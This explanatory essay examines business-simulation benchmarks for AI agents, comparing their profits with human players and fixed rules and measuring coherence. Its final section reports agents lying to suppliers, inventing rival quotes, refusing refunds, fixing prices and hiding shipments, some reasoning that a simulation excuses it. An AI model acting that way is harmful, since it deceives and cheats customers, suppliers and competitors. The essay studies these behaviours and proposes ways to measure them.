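Mini Amusement Parks comes closer to this than the vending tests. The player runs a park on a 20-by-20 grid and takes one action each morning, such as building a roller coaster, hiring a mechanic or changing a price. Simulated guests then wander the park, get hungry, spend money and go home. The easy game lasts 50 days. The medium game lasts 100, and the player must pay for research before building the better attractions. The score is the park's value at the end, most of it cash and the resale price of rides and shops.

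Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues took their human scores from an online leaderboard, where players could replay the same park as often as they liked and share strategies. The agents got the written manual and one attempt at a time, with a memory of the last five days. GPT-5, the best of six language models from 2025, reached 8.80% of the human score on the easy game and 4.44% on the medium one.

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues say that the human score is an upper bound and that people and agents played under different conditions. But their abstract reports without this caveat that experts outperform the agents by 11.4 times on easy and 15.3 times on medium, so a reader who stops there will assume the comparison is fair. The human score comes from a leaderboard, which keeps people's best attempts and leaves out the parks that went bankrupt, whereas the agents' scores are averages over nine games.

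Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tested whether practice would help the agents. Each agent got 100 days in a practice mode, where it could give itself money or undo an action, and it took notes to use in the real game.

| Model and difficulty | Without practice | With practice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, easy | 8.80% | 8.70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, easy | 2.28% | 0.44% |
| GPT-5, medium | 4.44% | 6.52% |
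| Grok 4, medium | 0.44% | 0.85% |

Most agents did no better with practice, and several did worse. Their notes often repeated the manual or drew a general lesson from one day's random variation. GPT-5's scores varied so much from game to game that its gain on medium could easily be luck. The 100 days of practice amount to only two games on easy, far less than a keen leaderboard player puts in. So the experiment shows that a little practice wasn't enough for these models, but it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from practice and how much from ability.

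A strong human score is still useful here because it shows what is achievable in the game. People built more valuable parks on medium than on easy, since they had twice as long to expand. The AI agents built less valuable parks on medium, where Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro spent more than 40% of their turns waiting. Without the human results, a reader might blame the low scores on the extra difficulty and miss that the extra 50 days were a chance to build a more valuable park.

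The park is also more practical because a person can finish a game in about 50 minutes. The player in the first Vending-Bench covered 67 days in five hours, and a full year at that speed would take about 27 hours, which may help explain why Andon Labs preferred a calculation.

### People against simple rules

Beating a person sounds like a high standard, but in these games people often lose to rules that fit on a postcard.

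Sterman's simple ordering rule was one such baseline, though it benefited from some hindsight. Diehl and Sterman (1995) made a related comparison in *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making*. Their players managed stock while sales changed, and the experimenters varied the delays and how strongly the players' decisions fed back into sales. In the more complicated versions, many players' corrections left them worse off than a rule that made no attempt to correct the stock.

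Playing repeatedly doesn't reliably fix this. In *Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets*, Paich and Sterman (1993) had people launch a new product and choose its price and production capacity. Demand for such a product grows quickly and then falls once most customers own one, and players tended to end up with too much capacity. They improved on average over several attempts but still fell far short of what was possible, and complicated markets hurt experienced players as much as beginners.

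An agent can therefore beat the average person and still do worse than a few lines of code. All four models that Joo and colleagues tested beat the rule with human-like settings but lost to a simple ordering rule.

For the amusement park simulation, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small program that chose only what to build or whom to hire. Fixed rules set the location, price and quantity of stock. The program scored 7.83% on the easy game, which was not measurably different from GPT-5's 8.80% and well ahead of the other five language models. GPT-5 cost $3.75 a game, while the small program cost almost nothing to run. A similar program that had to make every choice itself, and was given data on the whole park instead of a summary, scored 0.50%.

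Replacing some of an agent's decisions with a rule can also show where the agent goes wrong. The researchers let three language models choose what to build but used a rule to choose where. The rule chose among the four free squares nearest to the entrance and the existing buildings, favouring squares near water for rides and squares near busy paths for shops such as souvenir stalls. All three models did better with this rule. They all did worse when they were shown a picture of the park.

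This method could also work in a vending simulation. A fixed rule can't negotiate by e-mail, but a language model could write the e-mails while a rule sets order quantities and prices. If this mixed agent earns more than the model alone, the model's weakness is in its ordering or pricing. If it earns the same, the weakness is more likely to be in its negotiation.

### What each standard can tell

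| Standard | What the comparison reveals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Whether the agent beats a person's first attempt | First attempts are often terrible |
| Trained person | What somebody can achieve by learning the simulation | Slow and expensive to collect |
| Fixed rule | Whether the agent's judgement adds anything to a routine | The designer may tune it with hindsight |
| Optimum | How much money the agent misses | Often unknown, or reachable only with hidden information |

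In the newsvendor problem, the optimum is easy to calculate using only what the player knows, so it is the best standard for comparison. For a simulated year of vending, the designer can use the hidden demand formula to calculate the best price for one product, as in the iced tea example, but cannot calculate the best sequence of a few thousand e-mails, orders and price changes.

One partial substitute is to give an agent better foresight and see how much its score improves. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues let GPT-5 Nano, a small model, test five possible courses of action four days ahead in an exact copy of the simulator. Its score more than tripled, from 0.44% to 1.60% on the medium game. Bad predictions had clearly lowered its score a lot, but even with perfect ones it scored far below a practised person, so it must also have been considering the wrong plans.

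The fixed rule seems the most useful of the four for everyday testing. It costs little to run, gives the same result whenever demand is the same, and isn't affected by fatigue or training as a person is. But it must use only the information the agents get. RetailBench's hand-written rule used more, so it is closer to a ceiling. The designer should also tune the rule on different demand from that used in the test.

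A study should at least report the results of doing nothing and of following a decent fixed rule, over the same number of days and with the same scoring as the agents. For Vending-Bench 2, the do-nothing result needs no experiment, because an idle shop can't last the year. The fixed rule's result wouldn't change the ranking of the agents, but it could change how readers interpret their scores. If a rule with template e-mails earned $10,000, Andon Labs' September result of $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5 would look like a failure, and GPT-6 Sol's $14,428 would be a solid improvement on the rule. If the rule earned $20,000, no agent so far would have matched it.

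A study that makes claims about people also needs human players. Each should play at least three times, and the study should report their first and last results separately. If their scores varied as much as those of the student beer-game teams, even 30 players would let us estimate the average only to within about a third, so it would be better to report every score and show where the agent's falls among them. The study should also state the assumptions behind any calculated ceiling and not label that ceiling "human".

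Comparing agents with people is less expensive than the usual objection about cost suggests. At $20 an hour, paying a person to play a full simulated year at the original player's speed would cost about $545. Six runs of GPT-6 Astra cost $4,860, about as much as paying nine people.

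## Does a more coherent agent earn more?

The evidence so far suggests that coherence and earnings are only loosely related. In AutoVend, a simulation of 20 vending machines by Shi, Li and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted the smallest share of its stock and made the smallest pricing errors, yet it came fourth of five models. GPT-6.1 Sol made by far the largest pricing errors and finished with three times as much money as Sonnet.

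A coherent agent ought to keep waste low and prices accurate, though neither is the same thing as coherence, because both depend on remembering what is in stock and learning from past sales.

### Twenty machines and one warehouse

The machines stand at worksites, campuses, homes, offices and commercial sites such as hotels, and each holds 200 items. The agent chooses from 1,372 products. Orders take three days to reach a shared warehouse, and loading goods from there into a machine requires a site visit, which costs 35 yuan per machine per day regardless of how much is loaded. Goods in the warehouse therefore can't sell until they are moved to a machine, but frequent visits to a machine with few sales can cost more than it earns.

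Shi, Li and colleagues based customer demand on six months of sales records from 99 real machines, about 220,000 items in all. From these they estimated how popular each product is, how tastes differ between types of site and how busy each machine is. The simulator gives every product on a shelf an attraction score, which starts from its popularity and changes with its price, the weather and how full the machine is. A half-full machine, for example, loses about 29% of its attraction. If *W* is the total score of everything in a machine, then

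average purchases per day = *U* × *W* / (*U* + *W*)

That machine's average sales can't exceed *U*, however good its contents are. The simulator adds random daily variation and divides the purchases among the products in proportion to their scores.

To check the model, the researchers fitted it to earlier records and used it to predict sales at 67 machines over eight later weeks. Its prediction of total sales was within 0.7% of the real figure, but it was much less accurate for single machines in single weeks, where the errors added up to 47% of sales. Assuming that each machine would keep selling what it had sold over the previous four weeks gave errors of 56%.

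The researchers assumed price elasticities between 2.4 and 3.5, depending on the site, without checking how customers respond to prices. They also assumed the profit margins.

### The rule that beat four models

Unlike RetailBench, AutoVend also has a fixed-rule baseline that uses only the information available to the agents. The baseline estimates each product's average sales and their variability from the last 30 days, then uses the newsvendor formula to decide how much stock to hold.

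Suppose a drink sells four bottles a day on average, with a standard deviation of three. The stock has to last ten days, which is a week between restockings plus three days for delivery. If a missed sale loses 4 yuan of profit and a leftover bottle costs 1 yuan, the critical ratio is 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%. In the textbook version of such a rule, the target is

4 × 10 + 0.84 × 3 × √10 ≈ 48 bottles

where 0.84 is the number of standard deviations needed to cover demand 80% of the time. With 15 bottles in stock and 20 on order, the rule buys 13. It counts every bottle on the way, which hardly any of Sterman's beer-game players did. It also picks products by their past sales and adjusts prices by trial and error.

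The agents' results are averages of three runs in the same simulated world.

| Who runs the machines | Final net assets (yuan) | Coefficient of variation | Stock wasted | Pricing error (yuan per machine per day) | Average shelf space filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,350 | 11% | 0.60% | 30.18 | 89% |
| Fixed rule | 210,970 | 1% | 0.17% | 4.32 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,430 | 11% | 0.27% | 2.45 | 61% |
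| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133,920 | 20% | 1.85% | 4.22 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,040 | 11% | 0.16% | 1.32 | 32% |
| Kimi K3 | 91,520 | 46% | 0.60% | 3.29 | 42% |

All 15 agent runs finished with more than the 40,000 yuan they started with. All three GPT-6.1 Sol runs beat the rule and none of the other 12 did, so a few unlucky runs can't explain the other models' low averages. GPT-6.1 Sol cost about 80 times as much to run as DeepSeek, and its assets grew about 2.9 times as much.

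GPT-6.1 Sol, GLM-5.3-Flash and Sonnet were about equally consistent from run to run, although one earned far more than the others. An agent that understocks its machines in every run will get consistent results, and they will be consistently poor. (The rule's 1% isn't quite comparable, since it comes from three different demand sequences.)

### Why the careful agent earned so little

Sonnet's machines were completely empty on 25% of site-days, where a site-day is one machine on one day. An agent that barely stocks its machines will throw little away. Sonnet also earned the most gross profit per yuan of stock held, which is easier when an agent holds very little stock.

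The pricing score has a similar problem. It estimates how much more profit a machine could have made with better prices, given its stock at the time, so the estimate for an empty machine is zero, however bad its prices are.

Under AutoVend's assumptions, a well-stocked machine can miss out on a lot of profit by not raising its prices. If elasticity is 3 and the machine is full of the most popular products, the published formula implies that doubling every price would cut sales by only about 17%, because sales are close to their ceiling and customers have nothing cheaper in the machine to switch to. For products that cost 6 yuan and normally sell for 10, gross profit would almost triple. In a machine stocked like a typical real one, the same increase would cut sales by 69% and raise gross profit by less than a tenth.

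GPT-6.1 Sol had the fullest shelves and the best range of products of the five models, so it had the most to lose from imperfect prices. Its pricing error was about 109,000 yuan over 180 days and 20 machines, compared with less than 5,000 for Sonnet. Its stock and range don't fully explain this error, because the fixed rule chose an even better range and had a much smaller error. But the size of the error depends heavily on how customers are assumed to respond to prices, and nobody checked that assumption against real customers.

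Another AutoVend measure can favour a weak agent. Shi, Li and colleagues calculated how much more profit each agent could make by moving its existing products to better-suited sites. GPT-6.1 Sol fell 7% short of the best arrangement and the rule 3%. DeepSeek and Kimi also had little to gain, but only because they had chosen poor products that do badly at any site.

Sonnet was wasteful as well as cautious. Like Kimi, it often left machines empty while the products they needed were sitting in the warehouse. The goods were already paid for and cost rent every day, so waiting saved only the 35 yuan that a visit cost.

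### Slower growth and repeated mistakes

Net assets grew more slowly between days 136 and 165 than between days 16 and 45 in 13 of the 15 runs. This doesn't prove drift, because the first period falls around the Chinese New Year and the second in late spring, when the agents also held different stock. DeepSeek's gross profit rose, but extra warehouse rent and site visits offset most of the gain. The fixed rule could serve as a control because its method never changes, so only a slowdown greater than the rule's would suggest that the agents had drifted.

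Shi, Li and colleagues give four examples of mistakes. These examples are better evidence about coherence, but they can't show how common such mistakes are.

On day 170 of one run, Kimi K3 tried to restock seven sites from a warehouse holding 4,701 items. The simulator rejected all 49 of its requests because the warehouse didn't have enough of the products it requested. The agent had the total but hadn't checked how much of each product was in stock.

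In another run, Kimi placed the same order for 21 products six times between days 136 and 169. One of these products had sold nothing in that time. Kimi already had 2,158 units of it in the warehouse, costing about 65 yuan a day in rent, and bought 80 more. Overlooking stock it already held is a different mistake from the one beer-game players usually make, which is to overlook goods still on the way.

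DeepSeek visited a campus machine on day 125 and again on day 126, when it added four items. The machine made 5.14 yuan of gross profit between the visits, and the second visit cost 35 yuan.

The clearest example of incoherence is a small mistake by GLM-5.3-Flash. On day 163 it tried to send four units of a product to each of four sites when the warehouse had only three units left. After those requests were rejected, it sent the three units to one site. Five days later it made the same four impossible requests and fixed them the same way, because it hadn't changed the plan that caused the error.

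### Four combinations of coherence and profit

One can sort agents from several simulations by whether they behaved coherently and whether they earned much. This takes some judgement, because no simulation has an overall score for coherence.

| | High earnings | Lower earnings |
|---|---|---|
| **Coherent** | GPT-5.6 Sol with a simple loop, MerchantBench | Claude Opus 4.7, E-Commerce Bench |
| **Erratic** | GPT-5.5, E-Commerce Bench | Qwen3.5-Plus, E-Commerce Bench |

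In Shi, Tao and colleagues' online store, GPT-5.6 Sol with the minimal ReAct loop stayed active all year and earned more than any other model using that loop. Its three runs differed by only 3.3%. But it finished with 40,890 yuan, while the human players averaged 217,610. Steady work isn't enough by itself. A fixed rule that checked the same store every day finished with 24,480 yuan, behind 10 of the 16 combinations of model and loop. The rule was consistent but not fully coherent, because it never adapted its products to the season.

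In the year-long simulation by Fan and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 was the best negotiator and spent the smallest share of its money with dishonest suppliers, only 0.12%. It turned 100,000 yuan into 259,000 but came eighth of 18, probably because it closed only 74 purchases a year, while the top earner, GPT-5.6 Sol, closed 282.

GPT-5.5 came third in the same test with an average of 702,000 yuan, even though two of its five runs went bankrupt on day 17. Customers' payments take at least nine days to become available, and in those two runs it ran out of cash before any arrived. The other three runs must have averaged almost 1.2 million. The bankruptcies could reflect recklessness more than incoherence, and a score based on average wealth rewards a gamble that succeeds often enough. Qwen3.7-Max with the Hermes tools is a similar case in MerchantBench. It had the highest average of any AI set-up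 there, with a coefficient of variation of 55%.

Qwen3.5-Plus went bankrupt in four of five runs and never wrote a note. In one run it opened four shops on the first day and soon had three fifths of its money in stock, which it couldn't sell fast enough. Half of its 24 orders went to dishonest suppliers, and the business failed in May.

Cautious models earned less than the leaders in E-Commerce Bench. Three models always kept at least 15,000 yuan in the bank, and they finished sixth, tenth and eleventh. The two biggest earners had the smallest average cash reserves of the 14 models that never went bankrupt.

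### Which skills go with profit?

Fan and colleagues report six skill scores and final assets for all 18 models. Calculated from these figures, the rank correlation with earnings is about 0.68 for negotiation, 0.54 for avoiding large falls in assets and 0.40 for avoiding fraud. With 18 models, a correlation below about 0.47 could easily be due to chance.

The score that comes closest to measuring coherence has the weakest link to earnings of these, at about 0.30. It measures whether an agent remembers a good price. For each repeat purchase of the same item from the same honest supplier, Fan and colleagues calculate how much more the agent paid than the lowest price it had already got. They divide the average by what it would be if the same prices had come in random order. An agent that paid 10, 9 and then 8 yuan would score 0, and one that paid 8, 9 and then 10 would score 1.8. Only two models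 scored below 1, which means they did better than random order. Claude Fable 5 had the second-worst score, 1.57, but earned the second most.

Better habits tend to go with higher earnings, but an agent can be bad at one of them and still earn the most. GPT-5.6 Sol finished with 1.43 million yuan although it ranked 16th at avoiding fraud and paid dishonest suppliers about 689,000 yuan per run. Fraud does limited damage in this simulation because some dishonest suppliers overcharge only within the range of honest prices, and others deliver most of the goods. With harsher scams, the same behavior might have ruined the business.

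### Tracing profit to single decisions

The designer of a simulated market determines how much each skill is worth. Pan and colleagues measured this in Business Arena, their simulation of a cross-border shop, by running fixed strategies that differed in one skill at a time. Sensible pricing was worth about $50,000 more than the better of two bad pricing policies, while well-founded replies to customers were worth about $5,600 more than generic ones. This difference helps explain why Claude Opus 4.8 lost money in most of its runs even though it turned 84% of the inquiries it answered into sales, while Gemini 3.1 Pro converted 57% and earned the most.

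The weakest models lost money mainly by breaking the rules. The simulator fines a shop that sells without the required permits, and the fines rise with each violation up to a limit. The bottom six models paid between $18,400 and $51,750 in fines on average. With the fines added back, they would have finished with between $66,000 and $80,500. A shop that did nothing for the 30 simulated days would have had about $74,000 left after paying $200 a day in overheads, so the six models' trading roughly broke even. In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro noted that it had to fix a missing certificate, but it never applied for one and paid $80,000 in fines.

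Pan and colleagues also link each gain or loss to the decisions behind it. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash calculated the full cost of delivering a product to Brazil and made a margin of 31.5%, but it underestimated delivery costs for another product and lost 37%. The final profit combines these results, so a developer who looked only at that figure wouldn't know which habit to train and which to correct.

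Linking a profit to a decision doesn't prove that the decision caused it, since a well-priced product may have sold because of a festival. Business Arena allows a stronger test, which is to restore the business to the moment of the decision and try something else. Pan and colleagues used this feature to help Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, repeatedly branching its run and keeping the most promising branches. It finished with $108,878 when they chose branches every five days, but with $93,111 when they chose every day, which was no better than the best of six ordinary runs. This is a single experiment, but it suggests that the next day's results are a poor guide to whether a decision was good.

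### What to report beside profit

An agent can keep its business open to the last day and still lose money. In the June 2026 version of RetailBench, Zhang and colleagues found that two of seven models kept their supermarket open for all 180 days, and both finished with less than the 30,000 they had started with. DeepSeek-V4-Pro returned within a week to 73% of the products it had ordered or repriced, compared with 44% for GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 ended with more than twice as much money. GPT-5.5 gathered all the necessary information before 97% of its orders and price changes, but its prices were still 18% away from the most profitable ones on average. These figures come from each model's best runs, so they can't show how much follow-up matters, but they do show that gathering information and using it well need separate scores.

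Many process measures improve when an agent does less. Each should therefore come with a second measure that gets worse in that case.

| Measure | Report it with | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share of stock wasted | Share of days with empty shelves | Holding almost no stock avoids waste |
| Pricing error | How full the shelves are | An empty shelf can't have a wrong price |
| Money paid to dishonest suppliers | Number of purchases | An agent that rarely buys is rarely cheated |
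| Largest fall in assets | Share of money invested | Idle cash is safe but earns nothing |
| Share of decision times with any action | Share of actions that repeat a known mistake | A busy agent may be busy repeating errors |

The rate of repeated mistakes comes closest to measuring coherence, and it would be easy to collect. A simulator already records every request it rejects, so it could count how often an agent repeats an impossible request, as GLM-5.3-Flash did.

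Some failures should count against an agent however much it earns. *BizAgentBench* (2026) gives agents 50 customer requests and counts a strict success only if the agent reaches the goal, follows the required process and meets a separate set of protection requirements. Every agent would fail if this standard applied to every decision in a simulated year, but it would suit a short list of firm limits, such as a ban on trading without a permit. A high profit then couldn't hide a broken rule or a lie to a supplier.

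## How far do profits rest on lying and price-fixing?

Vending-Bench 2 does not lower an agent's score for lying. Andon Labs tells each agent that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance", so $100 gained by cheating a customer counts the same as $100 gained by choosing better snacks. If one agent bluffs its suppliers and another doesn't, the difference between their scores reflects both business skill and willingness to deceive.

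Bad behavior could still reduce profits indirectly in a simulation, for example if cheated customers stayed away. The demand formula in the first Vending-Bench doesn't include this effect. If the second version works the same way, an agent can refuse refunds without losing sales.

Competition in the Arena adds pressure. *Andon Labs*, a reference page about Anthropic's safety report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, quotes a warning that singles out "only the most profitable agents" after a year, which it describes as a threat to shut down the others. *Claude Opus 4.6* (Manthorpe, 2026) quotes an instruction to do "whatever it takes" to maximize the balance.

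Agents in the Arena can complain to their management by e-mail. In the July 2026 games that Сизов (2026) describes in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, management always replied that it had received the report and might or might not act on it, but it never intervened.

### What the agents did

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was the first model to attract wide attention for its conduct in the simulation. Andon Labs found that it fixed prices with rivals, deceived them, and exploited one that was desperate. It also lied to suppliers about exclusivity. Inc. reports that it offered a customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to pay it.

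Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview behaved in much the same way. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less often, and that the company found no cases of the other deceptive or power-seeking behavior. One Opus 4.8 agent considered whether a rival might report it for collusion, decided that the rules allowed collusion, and raised its main drink prices by about 34%.

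Claude Fable 5 partly returned to these tactics. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes an agent that planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the rival's prices. Another agent falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted less. In other business simulations that Andon Labs uses internally, Fable 5 formed price cartels in 9 of 12 runs, against 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. This is weak evidence that Fable 5 is more prone to collude, because if the two models were equally prone, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten.

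In Vending-Bench Arena, Fable 5 started every cartel in five games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to collude, but GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 started them all partly because it sent its rivals about six times as many e-mails as Opus 4.8 did. Even allowing for that difference, it wrote about coordinating prices more than twice as often.

Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. It also invented competitors' quotes when negotiating with suppliers, and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over the six games, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. The agent once recognized that fixing prices could break the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later moved towards similar deals. TechFeed adds that Opus 5 started wholesaling without being told to, and offered rivals bulk discounts if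 they followed its retail prices. It ignored refund complaints, rather than promising refunds and then withholding them as Opus 4.6 had done.

In September, Andon Labs reported a different mix of behavior in three newer models. Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and decided against it each time, but it lied to suppliers and refused refunds. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model the company had seen lie to suppliers. It also kept goods nobody had charged it for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds, and recorded in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

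### When is a false price a lie?

Agents often get prices wrong by accident, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window when it wrote the statement, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

Some cases are easy to identify as lies. On day 200, one Opus 5.5 agent that was looking for a new supplier multiplied the prices it had really been paying for drinks and snacks by about 0.79 and presented the results as its old distributor's prices. Poor memory is an unlikely explanation, because the prices were all wrong by the same proportion. The agent also said it had dealt with that distributor for months, when it had been about three weeks.

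Another Opus 5.5 agent was paying $1.35 for a soda. It asked its supplier to lower the price to $1.00 and was refused. Thirteen steps later, it told a competing supplier that it currently paid $1.00. Grok 4.7 did something similar when it asked one wholesaler to go from $2.55 to $2.45, then told another supplier that the first was "at" $2.45.

The rule can count an honest mistake as a lie when a model overlooks a price that is in its context window. It can also miss a lie about a price that has since dropped out of the window, if the model's reasoning doesn't mention the lie. Lies are therefore harder to detect when a model writes little about its reasons.

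A bigger limitation is that Andon Labs mostly gives examples. Without the number of lies per hundred e-mails to suppliers, we can't tell whether Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 lied constantly or only occasionally. The claim that a model "never lied" is stronger, but its strength depends on how many of that model's e-mails somebody checked.

### Do the dishonest agents earn more?

Not consistently. The balances below are from agents running a machine alone, while some of the conduct comes from Arena games.

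| Model | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented quotes, ignored refund requests, joined cartels |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, joined cartels |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
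| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Lied to suppliers and customers, joined cartels |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices, paid refunds |

The two models with the best conduct ranked first and last. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score of any model in September 2026, which shows that an agent can lead the table without lying. Astra might still have earned more by bluffing, so its result doesn't show that lying is useless.

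Comparing models from one company removes some of the other differences between them, but not enough to isolate the effect of collusion on profits. Opus 5.5 gave up collusion and earned $1,947 less than Opus 5, but giving it up can't have caused the drop, because these are the balances from playing alone, where there was nobody to collude with. The gap is also smaller than the $2,094 margin of error on Opus 5's score, so it may be mostly chance.

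Opus 4.8 is a harder case because it behaved better than Opus 4.7 but earned much less. Andon Labs lists several causes, none of which has to do with honesty. Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and in one run it paid more than $9,000 for a "membership". It also often left its machine mostly empty and rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run.

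But Opus 4.8 also paid suppliers about twice the prices Opus 4.7 had negotiated, and its honesty could be part of the reason. An agent that won't invent a rival quote has one fewer bargaining tool, though a good negotiator would still ask for less, threaten to leave and look for another supplier. Opus 4.8 also did much better when Andon Labs had it reason less before acting, which suggests that a good part of its trouble was technical.

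In the Arena, GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 using clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. This account comes from Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026), which relies on a post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had an interest in the result. When the two models ran machines alone, however, Opus 4.7 earned 45% more. Andon Labs called its own post "Bad Behavior Is Not Necessary", a title listed in the *‘GPT-5.5’ directory* on the writer Gwern's website. Misconduct isn't necessary, as that title says, but these results can't show whether it's profitable.

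### Why cartels may add little

In the Arena, price-fixing often doesn't last long enough to be the most profitable kind of misconduct, even though it raises the price of everything sold.

Сизов describes a typical case. Three agents were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that none of them sell below $2.15, and the others agreed. Sol then charged $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation but said it would not report Sol's conduct, which it regarded as competition rather than fraud. When Opus 5 then lowered its own price to $2.14, Sol complained to management and demanded punishment for Opus 5.

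To illustrate Sol's move with invented sales figures, suppose three agents each sell 20 bottles a day at the agreed price and make 65 cents a bottle, or $13.00 a day. According to Andon Labs, customers in the Arena almost always pick the cheapest option, so an agent that charges $2.14 could sell all 60 bottles and make $38.40. If the others match its price the next day, all three make $12.80. The agent that broke the agreement gains $25.40 on the first day and then loses 20 cents a day compared with keeping to it, so the loss would take 127 days to cancel the gain.

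The real deterrent to cutting prices is that rivals may go a cent lower instead of just matching the cut, and the price could then fall until nobody makes much. An Opus 4.8 agent used this threat to hold a cartel together, warning a rival that it would "bleed out first" in a price war.

Many agents broke their agreements anyway. Opus 5 broke 11 truces over its six games, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. After breaking a truce with Kimi, Opus 5 kept quiet about it for a week, while Kimi still faced low prices from both rivals.

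An agent that stays out of a cartel can also profit from it. If two rivals agree to charge $2.15, a third can undercut them at $2.14 without breaking any agreement. This may have helped GPT-5.5, which never joined the cartels. Fable 5 started all of them and came last of the three agents. Five games are too few to prove that the cartels hurt Fable 5, especially since it also earned less than Opus 4.7 when playing alone.

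Lies to suppliers are probably worth more than cartels, and perhaps more than refused refunds. The new supplier that heard the agent's false claim about $1.00 sodas matched that price, which saved the agent 35 cents a can. At 20 cans a day, that would come to about $2,550 over a year, while refusing 200 refunds of $3.50 each would save $700. But the lie may have been worth nothing, because the supplier might have agreed to $1.00 if the agent had just asked.

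### How to put a price on a lie

Nobody has yet run an experiment that separates the profits of misconduct from the rest. The first part could be small and cheap. An experimenter would save the simulation just before an agent sends an e-mail containing a false quote, then send the supplier one of three versions:

- the e-mail as the agent wrote it
- the same e-mail with the true price in place of the false one
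- the same request for a low price, with no mention of any other supplier

Each version would go out perhaps 20 times from the same saved moment, because the supplier's reply may vary. The difference in the agreed price between the first version and the third is how much the lie gained over just asking. Repeating this for a hundred such e-mails would take a few thousand short replies and give a fair estimate for a whole model.

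This would still miss later effects, such as an agent getting good prices too easily and no longer looking for better ones. Measuring those effects requires running full simulated years. One group of agents would play as usual. In a second group, a program would check every price and promise in outgoing e-mails against the agent's own records and return any e-mail with a false one for correction. It would also pay any refund due. In a third group, the program would return the same number of honest e-mails for rewording, to control for any effect of the interruptions themselves.

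A checker is better than an instruction to be honest for measuring how much profit depends on lying. An agent that has just read a warning about lying might also haggle less, and the experimenter would then wrongly attribute the profit lost from weaker haggling to honesty.

If final balances have a standard deviation of $2,000, which is a guess, detecting an effect of $1,000 takes about 64 runs per group. At September's prices, running all three groups would cost about $20,000 with GPT-6 Sol and $91,000 with Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Sol is the better choice because it lies to suppliers and costs less.

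Price-fixing needs a separate test in the Arena, in which the simulator blocks messages about prices but lets the agents trade. The experimenter should look at the agents' combined profit, since one agent's gain from breaking a truce is mostly another's loss. Having management fine the agents it catches fixing prices would also be worth testing. Andon Labs noticed that when Opus 4.8 turned down an unethical plan, it seemed to do so more because of the possible consequences than because the plan was wrong. If so, even a small fine might change its behavior a lot.

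Until somebody runs these tests, Andon Labs could at least report a second balance after subtracting unpaid refunds and the wholesale value of unbilled goods. This wouldn't require judging an agent's intentions.

### Is it only a game?

An agent in these simulations could reasonably conclude that bluffing is part of the game, because its goal mentions only money, the suppliers try to cheat it, and management ignores complaints. People lie in games too, and a poker player who bluffs isn't therefore likely to cheat a customer. *Una IA gestionó un negocio sin supervisión humana y eligió mentir, amenazar* (Miranda, 2026) is open to this objection, because it presents the Opus 5 results as the story of an AI that, left unsupervised, chose to lie, threaten and betray.

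Some agents reasoned that their actions mattered less in a simulation. Fable 5 wrote that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". According to Claude World, Andon Labs was not particularly worried about Opus 4.6, given the artificial setting. It was concerned that companies are moving from training helpful assistants to training models to achieve goals.

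Petersson has since answered the objection more directly. According to TechFeed, he argues that people can tell a video game from reality, but nobody has shown that AI models can reliably tell a benchmark from a real business. If a model lies whenever it believes it's in a simulation, it will also lie in a real business that it mistakes for one.

Fable 5's own reasoning also weakens the objection. In one run, it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Unlike a poker player who sees nothing wrong with bluffing, Fable 5 had already called the conduct wrong. Nor did it treat every action in the simulation as acceptable, since it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids conduct that is easy to detect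 rather than conduct that does the most harm.

The goal alone does not make agents lie, since GPT-6 Astra earned the most without lying. The differences between models are therefore real, at least in this setting. It is much less clear how far they extend to other settings, and Anthropic's own tests of Opus 5 suggest that they do not.

Anthropic said when it released Opus 5 in July that the model had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models, TechFeed reports. Opus 5 scored 2.3 overall for misaligned behavior, which was lower, and therefore better, than Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5. Andon Labs published its account of cartels and invented quotes a few days later.

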